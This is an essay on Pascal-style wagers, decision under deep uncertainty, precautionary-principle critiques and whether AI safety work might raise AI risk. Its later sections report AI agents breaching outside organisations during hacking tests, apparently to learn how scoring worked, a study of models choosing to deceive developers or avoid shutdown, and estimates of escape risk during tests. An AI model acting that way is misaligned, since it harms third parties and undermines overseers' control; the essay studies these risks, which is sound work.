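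In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues for suspending judgement in such cases, because the available information may give us no reason to choose one way of weighing conflicting considerations over others. Someone might respond by assigning precise weights to a range of candidate probabilities and averaging them. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which DiGiovanni wrote with Kollin and others, answers that this "borders on incoherence" for anyone who admits that the precise probabilities were arbitrary to begin with.

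Defenders of best guesses can reply that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. The evidence doesn't support using half and twice rather than 0.4 times and 2.5 times. Mogensen suggests letting probability functions belong to the set by degrees, which blurs the ends but requires someone to choose the degrees. Maximality also ignores where most of a range lies. *A note against the maximality rule* describes a person whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, three quarters of that range favours a pause, but under maximality the person has no preference.

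A person who suspends judgement may either act or refuse, but still has to make an arbitrary choice between them. Making that choice doesn't require believing that the chosen action has the higher expected value. Someone lost at a fork in the road can go left without thinking that left is more likely to be the correct way. An arbitrary best guess is a bigger problem when a wager's defender uses it to tell other people that they are obliged to act. In the example, the supposed obligation would disappear if the defender averaged the other ratio.

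### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far we have considered only hypotheses we can state. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't yet conceive of many of the futures that matter to a decision. The leverage formula requires hypotheses that together cover every possibility. We can complete the list with a catch-all for everything we have missed, but then we have to estimate how much good or harm an action does under it. DiGiovanni thinks our intuitions about a strategy's overall effects can't account for unknown factors precisely enough for us to compare strategies.

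Greaves paired each story about the unknown effects of helping an old woman across the road with an equally plausible counterpart, and concluded that they cancel. Nobody can do this with stories they haven't thought of. One would have to argue instead that the whole class of unknown effects is balanced, and it may not be when one option is an ambitious attempt to change the world and the other is to do nothing. Our ignorance doesn't show that the unknown effects are mostly harmful either.

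DiGiovanni says that preferring one action to another requires a reason to expect that an ideal judge, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* questions this standard and argues that we can predict the judge's verdict indirectly. A patient who doesn't know everything a drug does may still expect a fully informed doctor to choose it, because similar drugs have usually helped. That kind of reasoning needs a track record, and Mogensen doubts that efforts to shape the far future have one, because their results take too long to appear for anyone to observe them.

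### Setting incomparable effects aside

Many people would donate to the malaria charity anyway, reasoning that it clearly helps children and the rest is guesswork. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a decision rule, which they call bracketing. The simpler version leaves out every beneficiary for whom the evidence doesn't settle which option is better, and adds up the expected effects on everyone else. In the charity example, it leaves out people in the future, because the effects on them are uncertain. The child with malaria gains 10 units from the nets and the sick child gains 1 from the wish, so the nets are better under this rule.

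This version can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit whatever happens, plus 10 units to Bob if a claim is true or to Carl if it is false. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 units to Carl if the claim is true or to Bob if it is false. Someone who has no idea how likely the claim is can't say which option is better for Bob or for Carl. This version therefore leaves both of them out and recommends A, because A is better for Ann. Yet A produces 11 units in total whether or not the claim is true, while B produces 20.

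Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. If the comparisons for those groups don't conflict, they determine which option is better overall. Here the largest such group is all three people, so B is better.

Brian Hedden's work on a related principle suggests an objection to bracketing. He says that when two options are incomparable for one person, a benefit to someone else need not decide between them, because "there was no tie to be broken". A small benefit, like the sponsor's payment, breaks a tie only when the other considerations are equal. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since they propose that incomparable effects provide no reason either way. They also concede that bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with each one better than the next. They adapt the method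 for sequences of choices so that a person who follows it doesn't give up value without gaining anything.

If bracketing is right, poor evidence can sometimes defeat a wager. In the example with stakes of 5,000, suppose the person who gives up 1 unit to act is one beneficiary and future generations together are another. The evidence doesn't settle whether acting is better for future generations, so bracketing leaves them out. Only the 1-unit loss then counts, and bracketing recommends against acting. But if the future people who would gain under the favourable hypothesis are different from those who would lose under the mirror hypothesis, acting is clearly better for one group and clearly worse for the other, and bracketing gives no verdict. Kollin and colleagues leave open whether the beneficiaries should be people, short episodes in people's lives or regions of space and time, so a critic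 who relies on bracketing has to defend a way of dividing up the future.

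## Do arguments for precaution meet the same objection?

Governments often have to respond to a threat before anyone can say how likely it is. Many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry about human health and the environment. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to control pollution, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) mentions variations in at least fourteen international documents. One of the best-known statements, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats of harm even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

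Arguments for precaution are often wagers, and some of their defenders welcome the comparison with Pascal. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* discusses models that predict a global catastrophe if certain human activities continue. Because the models are uncertain and ethical arguments for acting on them don't persuade everyone, Haller argues from self-interest, in parallel with Pascal and the philosopher William James. Pascal's critics would ask whether the precaution could also cause a catastrophe.

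### Manson's catastrophe principle

The philosopher Neil Manson raised this objection in papers published in 1999 and 2002. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition describes the harm that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition sets the evidence needed to connect the activity with the harm. The remedy is what people should do when a case meets both conditions, such as banning the activity, regulating it or paying for research into alternatives.

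In the version that Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as possible. It is enough that, for all anyone knows, the activity could cause the harm. Applied to a ban, his objection has five steps:

1. If an activity might cause a catastrophe, we should forbid it, however weak the evidence.
2. For all anyone knows, this activity might cause a catastrophe, so we should forbid it.
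3. For all anyone knows, forbidding the activity might also cause a catastrophe.
4. By the same reasoning, we should not forbid it.
5. The principle therefore gives us no reason to choose the ban over the activity.

*Precautionary Principle*, a set of student notes on Manson's framework, illustrates the objection with greenhouse gases. These gases might cause a catastrophe, so the precautionary principle implies that we should ban them. But a ban might cause an economic crisis that leads to a world war and a nuclear holocaust, so the principle also implies that we should not ban them.

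The possibility that the ban leads to nuclear war is a mirror hypothesis, because the ban would then do about as much harm as its supporters hoped to prevent. Turner and Hartzell compare such possibilities to a God who punishes self-interested belief, like the one in Stephen's objection to Pascal. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed an early precautionary principle in 1984, wrote that we should give "the prophecy of doom" more attention than "the prophecy of bliss". His rule favours a ban if the ban's opponents promise only prosperity, but it doesn't tell us which side to choose when both predict doom.

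According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on the argument, Manson concluded that a possible catastrophe cannot rationally compel us to adopt a remedy unless we know the remedy will not lead to catastrophe. This requirement is too strict. Suppose greenhouse gases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and banning them would remove that chance but create a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally bad war. We would not know the ban was safe, but it would make a catastrophe 100 times less likely.

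This difference doesn't matter under the catastrophe principle, because every possibility counts equally. Manson's objection therefore succeeds for the same reason that a barely possible god defeats Pascal's original argument, in which any probability above zero is enough. The objection doesn't show that the ban is as dangerous as the gases. A defender could restrict the principle to remedies that could not cause a catastrophe, but as long as bare possibility counts, every remedy could cause one, so the principle would never apply.

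### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version he attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He calls this version "literally paralyzing" because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all create such risks.

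His examples come from actual disputes over regulation. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and contributes to global warming. Long trials of new medicines protect patients from unsafe drugs but delay drugs that could save them. Some substitutes for asbestos can cause cancer.

Sunstein also discusses a proposal to lower the limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved from about five to more than a hundred lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had to dig wells, which had even worse water.

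Manson and Sunstein both conclude that the precautionary principle recommends against its own precautions. Manson needs only a conceivable catastrophe from taking the precaution, which a critic can always invent. Sunstein needs a real risk, such as pollution from coal, and has to find one in each case. Requiring plausible evidence may therefore answer Manson's objection, but it does not answer Sunstein's, because he already builds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility into the strong principle to avoid "palpable absurdity".

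Limiting the principle to catastrophes, by contrast, excludes many of Sunstein's examples, since neither arsenic nor the wells threaten civilisation, but not Manson's example of nuclear war.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. It says he assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of action and inaction are usually equal. But most formulations mention severe dangers, and case studies suggest that the risks of regulating and not regulating are typically unequal. The complaint about severity is fair, but Sunstein's objection doesn't require equal risks. If a large risk and a small one are both enough to trigger the strong principle, it forbids both options unless its defenders add an instruction to compare the risks.

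Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. In his example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss of $19.80. People buy insurance because of this preference, and precaution can look like insurance. But an insurance premium is a small, predictable loss, so the comparison fails if the precaution could itself cause a disaster.

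### Gardiner's limit to realistic outcomes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner shares Manson's worry about mere possibilities. In 2006 he proposed a "core" precautionary principle limited to realistic outcomes. It is a restricted form of the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. (The maxmin rule discussed earlier compares lowest expected values instead.) Without restrictions, maximin ranks warming and a ban equally if both could end in equally terrible catastrophes.

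Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists four conditions under which Gardiner recommends a precaution: we know nothing about the probabilities of the outcomes, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, we lose very little by taking it, and every alternative might end in catastrophe.

These conditions prevent the contradiction in the greenhouse gas example. If a nuclear war is not a realistic result of the ban, Gardiner's principle excludes it. If it is realistic, the ban isn't certain to avoid catastrophe, and the principle does not apply.

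Gardiner avoids counter-wagers by limiting the principle to cases that have no realistic ones, but it then applies to very few decisions. Steel points out that Gardiner's conditions make the choice easy, so many rules that usually disagree with maximin would recommend the same precaution. Critics such as Sunstein add that nobody needs a special principle to justify cheap and certain protection, and that real environmental policy usually involves hard trade-offs.

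Gardiner's conditions also seem to conflict, because people who know nothing about probabilities could not tell which outcomes are realistic. His best answer is probably that a rough judgement requires less evidence than a numerical probability. A doctor may have no idea how often a new drug will damage the liver, but still know that liver damage is a more serious possibility than a curse. This answer concedes that people know something about probabilities, but it leaves enough uncertainty for the principle to be useful.

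The philosopher Catriona McKinnon also relies on a judgement of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares the worst results of acting and not acting on climate change. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people waste money on precautions they turn out not to need. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon argues that justice requires avoiding the nightmare, even if nobody can estimate its probability. But wasted money is the worst result of precaution only if precaution could not plausibly cause an economic collapse that ends in war, so her argument needs evidence about the effects of climate policy as well as about the climate.

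### Steel's consistency requirement

Defenders of the precautionary principle often propose a fixed threshold of evidence that a threat must reach before it counts. Steel argues that this does not remove the contradiction, because if the precaution's own harmful effects also reach the threshold, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

Steel also rejects Per Sandin's suggestion that the context determines which danger matters. Sandin's example is a doctor who gives a patient antibiotics before surgery. The precaution is against infection, so in this context Sandin would leave out the possibility that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. Steel replies that people choosing a general policy on antibiotics are not justified in ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

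Steel instead proposes a requirement he calls consistency, under which a version of the precautionary principle can justify a precaution only if it does not also recommend against it. A version specifies a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. If several precautions meet this requirement, a second one, efficiency, favours the less costly ones. Steel applies consistency to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle could not justify a pre-emptive war in those circumstances if no version of it could consistently recommend one.

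In the greenhouse gas example, suppose that scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which emissions could cause a catastrophe, while a war caused by a ban is merely conceivable. Neither is an established effect. The result then depends on the standard of evidence:

| Evidence required | Does the threat from emissions count? | Does the threat from a ban count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
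| Bare possibility | Yes | Yes | The principle forbids both |
| A plausible mechanism | Yes | No | The principle supports a ban |
| An established causal link | No | No | The principle gives no advice |

Only the middle standard produces a consistent recommendation, and it does so because the evidence for the two threats differs. Steel has therefore turned Manson's objection into a requirement for stronger evidence for one threat than for the other. One version he favours requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, which was also one of the tests for a mirror hypothesis.

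If both threats have plausible mechanisms and meet the harm condition, the middle standard forbids both options too. Nuclear power and coal may be an example. A consistent defender then has to drop the ban or find a precaution with less dangerous side effects.

### Where should the threshold be?

A critic can argue that the second row of the table is wrong. Economic depressions have contributed to wars before, and several countries have nuclear weapons, so a ban could lead to nuclear war through steps that historians and political scientists understand. A defender can answer that every step would have to happen, which makes the sequence much less likely than any single step. The two sides then disagree about whether the sequence is plausible enough to count.

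This is still progress, because evidence can affect the answer, whereas no similar evidence could help someone choose between two invented gods. Economists can study how badly a ban would damage the economy, and historians can study how often such damage has led to war.

But the threshold cannot be too high. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the principle requires, the less useful it is under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant for. They call the question of how much evidence to require "the threshold problem". Intuition is a poor substitute for evidence here. For many years people thought forest fires always harmed the environment, but ecologists have since found otherwise.

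Regulators also have to decide how to weigh evidence of different quality. Suppose a poorly tested model puts the chance of one catastrophe at 20%, and a well-tested model puts the chance of another at 2%. Regulators would favour the first warning if they based their threshold on the stated probability, but the second if they based it on the model's reliability.

Unless it exempts small risks, a principle that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe could reject any benefit because of a tiny increase in risk. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* considers two kinds of exemption and proves that each violates a condition that he thinks any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. Exemptions can also let small risks add up. If a regulator ignores any activity that adds less than one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, it would not object to any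 of a hundred activities that each add half that amount, though together they would add about 50 in a million.

Consistency doesn't always determine the answer either. Suppose a pesticide might, through a plausible but unproven mechanism, destroy most life in the oceans, while strong evidence shows that banning it would cause thousands of deaths from hunger. One version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. It forbids the pesticide but permits the ban, because the deaths from hunger fall short of a global catastrophe. Another version forbids anything that strong evidence shows will kill thousands. It forbids the ban but permits the pesticide, because the evidence of danger to the oceans is too weak.

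Each version passes its own test. Steel also rejects decision rules that let scientific uncertainty block action against grave environmental dangers, which gives some support to the version that protects the oceans. But choosing still means weighing a larger harm against better evidence. The leverage rule does this by multiplying stakes by probabilities. A threshold avoids the multiplication when nobody has reliable probabilities, but setting the threshold requires a similar judgement.

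A better response is often to change the precaution. An immediate worldwide ban on greenhouse gas emissions could plausibly cause an economic collapse, while a gradual reduction is much less likely to do so. The gradual reduction may also prevent less warming, so its defender has to show that it reduces the danger enough to be worthwhile.

Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. A small disagreement about plausibility could then lead a government to do somewhat more or less, instead of everything or nothing. Research itself usually has few dangers, but waiting for the results can be dangerous if the harm would be irreversible by the time they arrive.

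## Could work on AI safety make AI more dangerous?

Most AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or to find out when they don't. It forbids nothing, so it seems to have few dangers of its own. Its supporters often defend it with a wager, arguing that an AI takeover would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Critics answer with mirror hypotheses, under which the research makes a takeover more likely. Some of these hypotheses are supported by experiments or actual incidents. The next example, a wager about AI that has no evidence at all, shows what the others lack.

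### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user named Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. According to the forum's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko imagined a powerful future AI that wants what is best for humanity and therefore wants to exist as soon as possible. To give people a reason to create it sooner, it might torture anyone who had thought of such an AI but hadn't helped create it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

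Torturing people cannot change what they did before the AI existed, so the AI seems to have no reason to do it. Roko relied on unorthodox decision theories in which two agents' choices can be linked even though neither causes the other. If two copies of one program play a game against each other, both will make the same move, so each does better by cooperating. Similarly, a person who could predict the AI accurately enough might give in to a threat that it would carry out only later. Yudkowsky, who had proposed one of these theories, replied that nobody knows a future AI in nearly enough detail. He added that the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat without spending resources on carrying it out.

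People often retell the basilisk as a reason to help build AI. Roko drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, since an AI can't punish anyone if it is never built.

*Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion, applies the many-gods objection to Roko's basilisk. A different AI might punish people for obeying it, and would have a motive at least as good as the basilisk's, because people who give in to blackmail encourage more of it. Yudkowsky suggested soon after Roko's post that a friendly AI would probably cancel out the effects of anything people did under such a threat. Punishing them would go further than he proposed, but it would be no more extreme than what the basilisk is supposed to do.

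One participant objected that future AIs will not be a random sample of all possible minds. Developers build AI to do something useful, which makes some AIs far more likely than others, so a critic can't just name a second AI and claim that the two threats cancel. That is right as a general rule, but it supports the basilisk argument only if useful AIs are more likely to punish people who didn't build them than people who did. Nobody in the discussion gave a reason to think so, and a company that wants software to run a factory has no use for either policy. The two threats therefore cancel about as well as those of two invented gods, leaving only the ordinary drawbacks of devoting one's life to a machine out of fear.

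### Does trying to help usually help?

Sanjay's post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* applies its Reversal/Inconsistency Test, which rejects any argument that supports two incompatible actions equally well, to AI safety. The example assumes that human-level AI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving in the next 200 years. It also assumes that humanity has less than a 50% chance of survival if this happens before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of more than 50 million lives, so safety research looks worthwhile even if human-level AI is this unlikely.

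Sanjay then asks whether the research would make AI safer or less safe. Researchers might accidentally speed up AI development, send the whole field in the wrong direction through early mistakes, or build the moral errors of 2022 into later systems. Sanjay concludes that the problem with the argument is that nobody knows which actions would help, not that the AI is unlikely.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the machine is two centuries away. Someone guessing about such a machine has nothing to test their ideas on, but researchers today can experiment on AI systems that already deceive people and ignore instructions. The example therefore gives little support to the view that these researchers' work is as likely to do harm as good.

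One commenter replied that people who try to increase something are generally more likely to increase it than to decrease it. With the future of humanity at stake, even a weak tendency of this kind could justify the research.

Another commenter pointed out that a person who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger could use the same reasoning, since they may also be trying to prevent a catastrophe. Trying to do something is evidence that it will succeed mainly when people can see the results and correct their mistakes. For example, a cook who wants saltier soup can taste it and add more salt. Safety researchers can measure some effects of their methods on existing models, but they can't yet observe whether those methods prevent a takeover.

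Measurement can also show that well-meant work does harm. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including stories about evil computers and research papers about AI that deceives its developers. If models imitate the AI described in that text, people who write about the danger could be adding to it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

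The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

This mirror hypothesis is less far-fetched than it sounds, because it has a mechanism and some experimental support. It is still a poor argument against safety research. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included science fiction as well as technical papers, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't measure the influence of safety researchers. The added stories of misbehaviour made no difference on a second set of questions about topics the documents had not covered. After the further training that developers usually give a model before release, the model that had read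 those stories was less misaligned than the ordinary one, although other ways of adding them did cause a lasting increase. Publishing warnings may therefore do some harm, but people can reduce it without stopping the research by also publishing good examples, which worked far better in the experiment than deleting the warnings.

### Research that also makes AI more useful

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people judge favourably. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, and critics complained that a safety technique had made AI more profitable and so brought the danger nearer.

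Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that safety researchers probably account for little of the field's progress, because they are a small part of it and are not trying to speed it up. He also argued that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially important, and he thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

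A commenter disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that most of its success was due to RLHF. The commenter later cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved so badly that the commenter considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer guessed that Sydney had been trained without RLHF. If that guess was right, imitation was not an adequate substitute for RLHF.

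The two sides disagreed less once they estimated the size of the effect. The commenter estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Someone replied with an estimate that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The commenter thought the extra money might matter three to five times as much as average investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI.

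To compare this with the benefits, suppose that each additional year of preparation lowers the probability of takeover by 2 percentage points. That figure is invented to show the scale. Losing four weeks would then raise the probability by about 0.15 points, and losing five times as long would raise it by about 0.8. RLHF research is worth doing if it lowers the probability by more than the lost time raises it.

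Christiano thought the benefits were significant because more ambitious alignment methods build on RLHF, and because researchers learn more from a working system than from speculation about one. He conceded that if this approach to alignment can't work, most of the benefits aren't real, which would be a strong argument against RLHF. Another commenter claimed that the research must have been harmful overall if it made AI more capable and nobody else would have done it, but the speed-up still has to be weighed against the benefits. On the estimates in the discussion, the speed-up lowers the value of the research, but makes it harmful overall only if the safety benefits are very small.

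Some work may be safety work in name only. To look for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of ordinary capability tests on 26 chat models into a single score for each model, then calculated how closely safety results followed that score across the models. On every safety test, a higher result means a safer model.

| Test | What a model has to do | Correlation with general capability |
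|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four tests mostly measure what capability tests already measure. A company could score higher on them just by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety. The last two tests are different. More capable models flattered their users more, so research on flattery addresses a problem that general progress seemed to make worse.

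Critics of safety research sometimes infer too much from these correlations. Stronger models score higher on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't follow that research on truthfulness makes models stronger. A project that achieves only what larger models would have achieved anyway has almost no benefit and wastes its funders' money, but it does harm only if it also speeds up AI development.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models the difference between wasted and harmful money. It describes a fund for alignment research whose spending partly leaks into capabilities, and derives a critical level that this leakage must stay below. The critical level is higher if dangerous systems are far from deployment or if the research produces a lot of safety per unit of leakage, and lower if much safety work remains. The fund would pay only for projects whose measured leakage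 is comfortably below the critical level. Measurement is the weak point, because the proposal relies on correlations like those of Ren and colleagues, which describe tests across many models rather than the effect of any one project.

Successful alignment could also do harm by making AI obey the wrong people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the size of this effect is an empirical question and that the effect is not a sufficient reason to give up on alignment. It recommends looking for methods that reduce the risk of takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use alignment methods, also opposes halting alignment work, because misaligned systems will do more damage as people give them more autonomy. In both cases the best alternative to a risky alignment project is a less risky one, so the danger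 of misuse is a reason to choose between projects rather than to do nothing.

### Companies founded for the sake of safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as their main stated concern. The wager behind such companies is that somebody will build very powerful AI, so careful people should be among the leaders when it is built. The counter-wager is that one more well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, including the careful people.

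The main evidence that work on AI safety could make AI more dangerous is what happened after ChatGPT's launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after it launched, and said they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. The commenter who debated Christiano in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* believed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

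The reply was that language models had become much better than the public realised, and that some company would soon have shown this if OpenAI hadn't. Researchers at Google with no connection to alignment had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without OpenAI. But even if a rival would have arrived anyway, OpenAI could still have made it arrive sooner, and the timing matters to this argument.

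*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how competition can undermine safety work. If competition doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to use or study each generation of AI systems before developers replace it. Some methods of controlling AI work only within a certain range of capability, so they are less useful if developers can't stay within that range. Competition also encourages companies to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

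The earlier assumption that a year of preparation lowers the probability of takeover by 2 percentage points allows a rough comparison. Suppose a new company has a 20% chance of leading the field when it matters, and would lower the probability of takeover by 5 points if it led. Its expected benefit is 1 point, which equals the loss from bringing advanced AI six months closer. If the company's presence brings AI only three months closer, the loss is 0.5 points and founding it is still a good idea. If it brings AI a year closer, the loss is 2 points and the founders have made a takeover more likely.

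An effect of that size is plausible for a company that raises billions of dollars and releases leading products, but hardly for a single research technique. This mechanism can therefore reverse the sign of the expected value, and we can't infer from the founders' good intentions whether their effect is more or less than six months. The benefit and the loss also rest on different kinds of evidence that are hard to compare, which makes this a case of complex cluelessness.

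The argument applies more to founding and financing these companies than to working at them. Someone who joins an existing company's safety team doesn't create a competitor. They may free colleagues to work on capabilities or make the company more respectable, but these effects are much smaller than the effect of adding a company to the race. A critic who says "safety work" caused the race has to specify which work, because declining to found a company has different consequences from declining a job.

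### Tests that cause the harm they look for

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what protections a model needs before release. In 2026 some of these tests harmed outsiders. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations with faulty set-ups (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

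Few counter-wagers have evidence this direct. Testing models for danger has already caused harm. Even so, the harm so far has been an ordinary side effect of testing. These breaches were tiny compared with a takeover, and the models would have had the same abilities if nobody had tested them. Criminals might then have been the first to discover those abilities.

As models improve, testing could create the kind of danger it is meant to prevent. If a system is capable of starting a takeover, a test in which it tries to break into computers might give it the opportunity. Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and that testing it first would halve this, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the model has a 2% chance of escaping during the test, and that one escape in twenty leads to catastrophe. The test then adds 0.1 points of risk, so it is still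 worth running. It becomes harmful overall if the chance of escape exceeds 10%. Two leading companies had serious containment failures in the same year, which is a reason not to assume that this chance is negligible.

But developers can make the tests safer instead of abandoning them. They can disconnect the test computers from the internet, have outsiders check the set-up, and stop testing while they fix a fault. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. If better isolation reduced the chance of escape from 2% to 0.2%, the added risk would fall to 0.01 points. The breaches are a strong reason to spend more on containment. They are a reason to abandon the tests only if containment can't be made good enough, and in that case releasing the model would probably be a mistake too.

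### Would a pause backfire?

If competition leaves too little time for safety research, the obvious remedy is to slow down or stop. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben puts the case for stopping in the form of Pascal's wager. The destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, so if AI has any plausible chance of causing it, no finite benefit can justify creating AI. Leben's counter-wager is that humanity might need superintelligent AI to survive some other threat, in which case never creating it would also lead to extinction. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, and that the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, then decide in favour of building it.

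The losses cancel only if we use the arithmetic that made Duncan's SAFE BET and LONG SHOT equally good. If building AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and not building it has a 0.1% chance, building it is far more dangerous, even if both dangers are plausible enough to meet Leben's standard.

His counter-wager also targets people who would never build AI, but a pause only delays it. If humanity eventually needs superintelligence for protection, a five-year pause leaves humanity unprotected for five more years. At a 0.1% annual risk from threats that AI would have prevented, this adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk. A pause that made AI much safer would easily outweigh that increase.

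The public argument in 2026 was mostly about whether to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the need to pace development, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its own model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

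If Zuckerberg is right, a coordinated slowdown is less valuable, and Trump's point is most naturally read as being about a slowdown's downsides. Neither point implies that slowing down would make a takeover more likely. Opponents of a pause who want a mirror hypothesis have to show how a pause would increase that danger.

A pause could plausibly make AI more dangerous in two ways. Developers who ignore it, who would probably be less careful, could overtake those who respect it. Progress could also be more abrupt once the pause ends. Christiano made a similar argument against holding back RLHF, saying that people would underestimate what AI could do and then rush to catch up. Supporters of a pause can respond, drawing on *Against racing to AGI*, that a real pause would give safety researchers more time with each generation of systems and weaken the incentive to neglect safety.

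Either side could be right, depending on whether developers comply with the pause. Suppose a five-year pause lowers the probability of takeover by 4 percentage points if all the leading developers comply, and raises it by 6 points if some of them secretly continue. The pause then reduces the risk of takeover only if the chance of compliance is above 60%. Adding the 0.5 points for other threats raises that threshold to 65%. Leben's counter-wager therefore weakens the case for a temporary pause only slightly, while cheating can reverse it.

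People can investigate and change the chance of compliance with a pause, unlike the preferences of an unknown god. Governments can count advanced chips, inspect data centres and find out how much computing power a secret project would need. They can also agree that nobody has to stop until inspectors are in place. If the inspections fail, the pause never begins, and the careful developers have not given up their lead.

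## Does the leverage rule favour short timelines or long ones?

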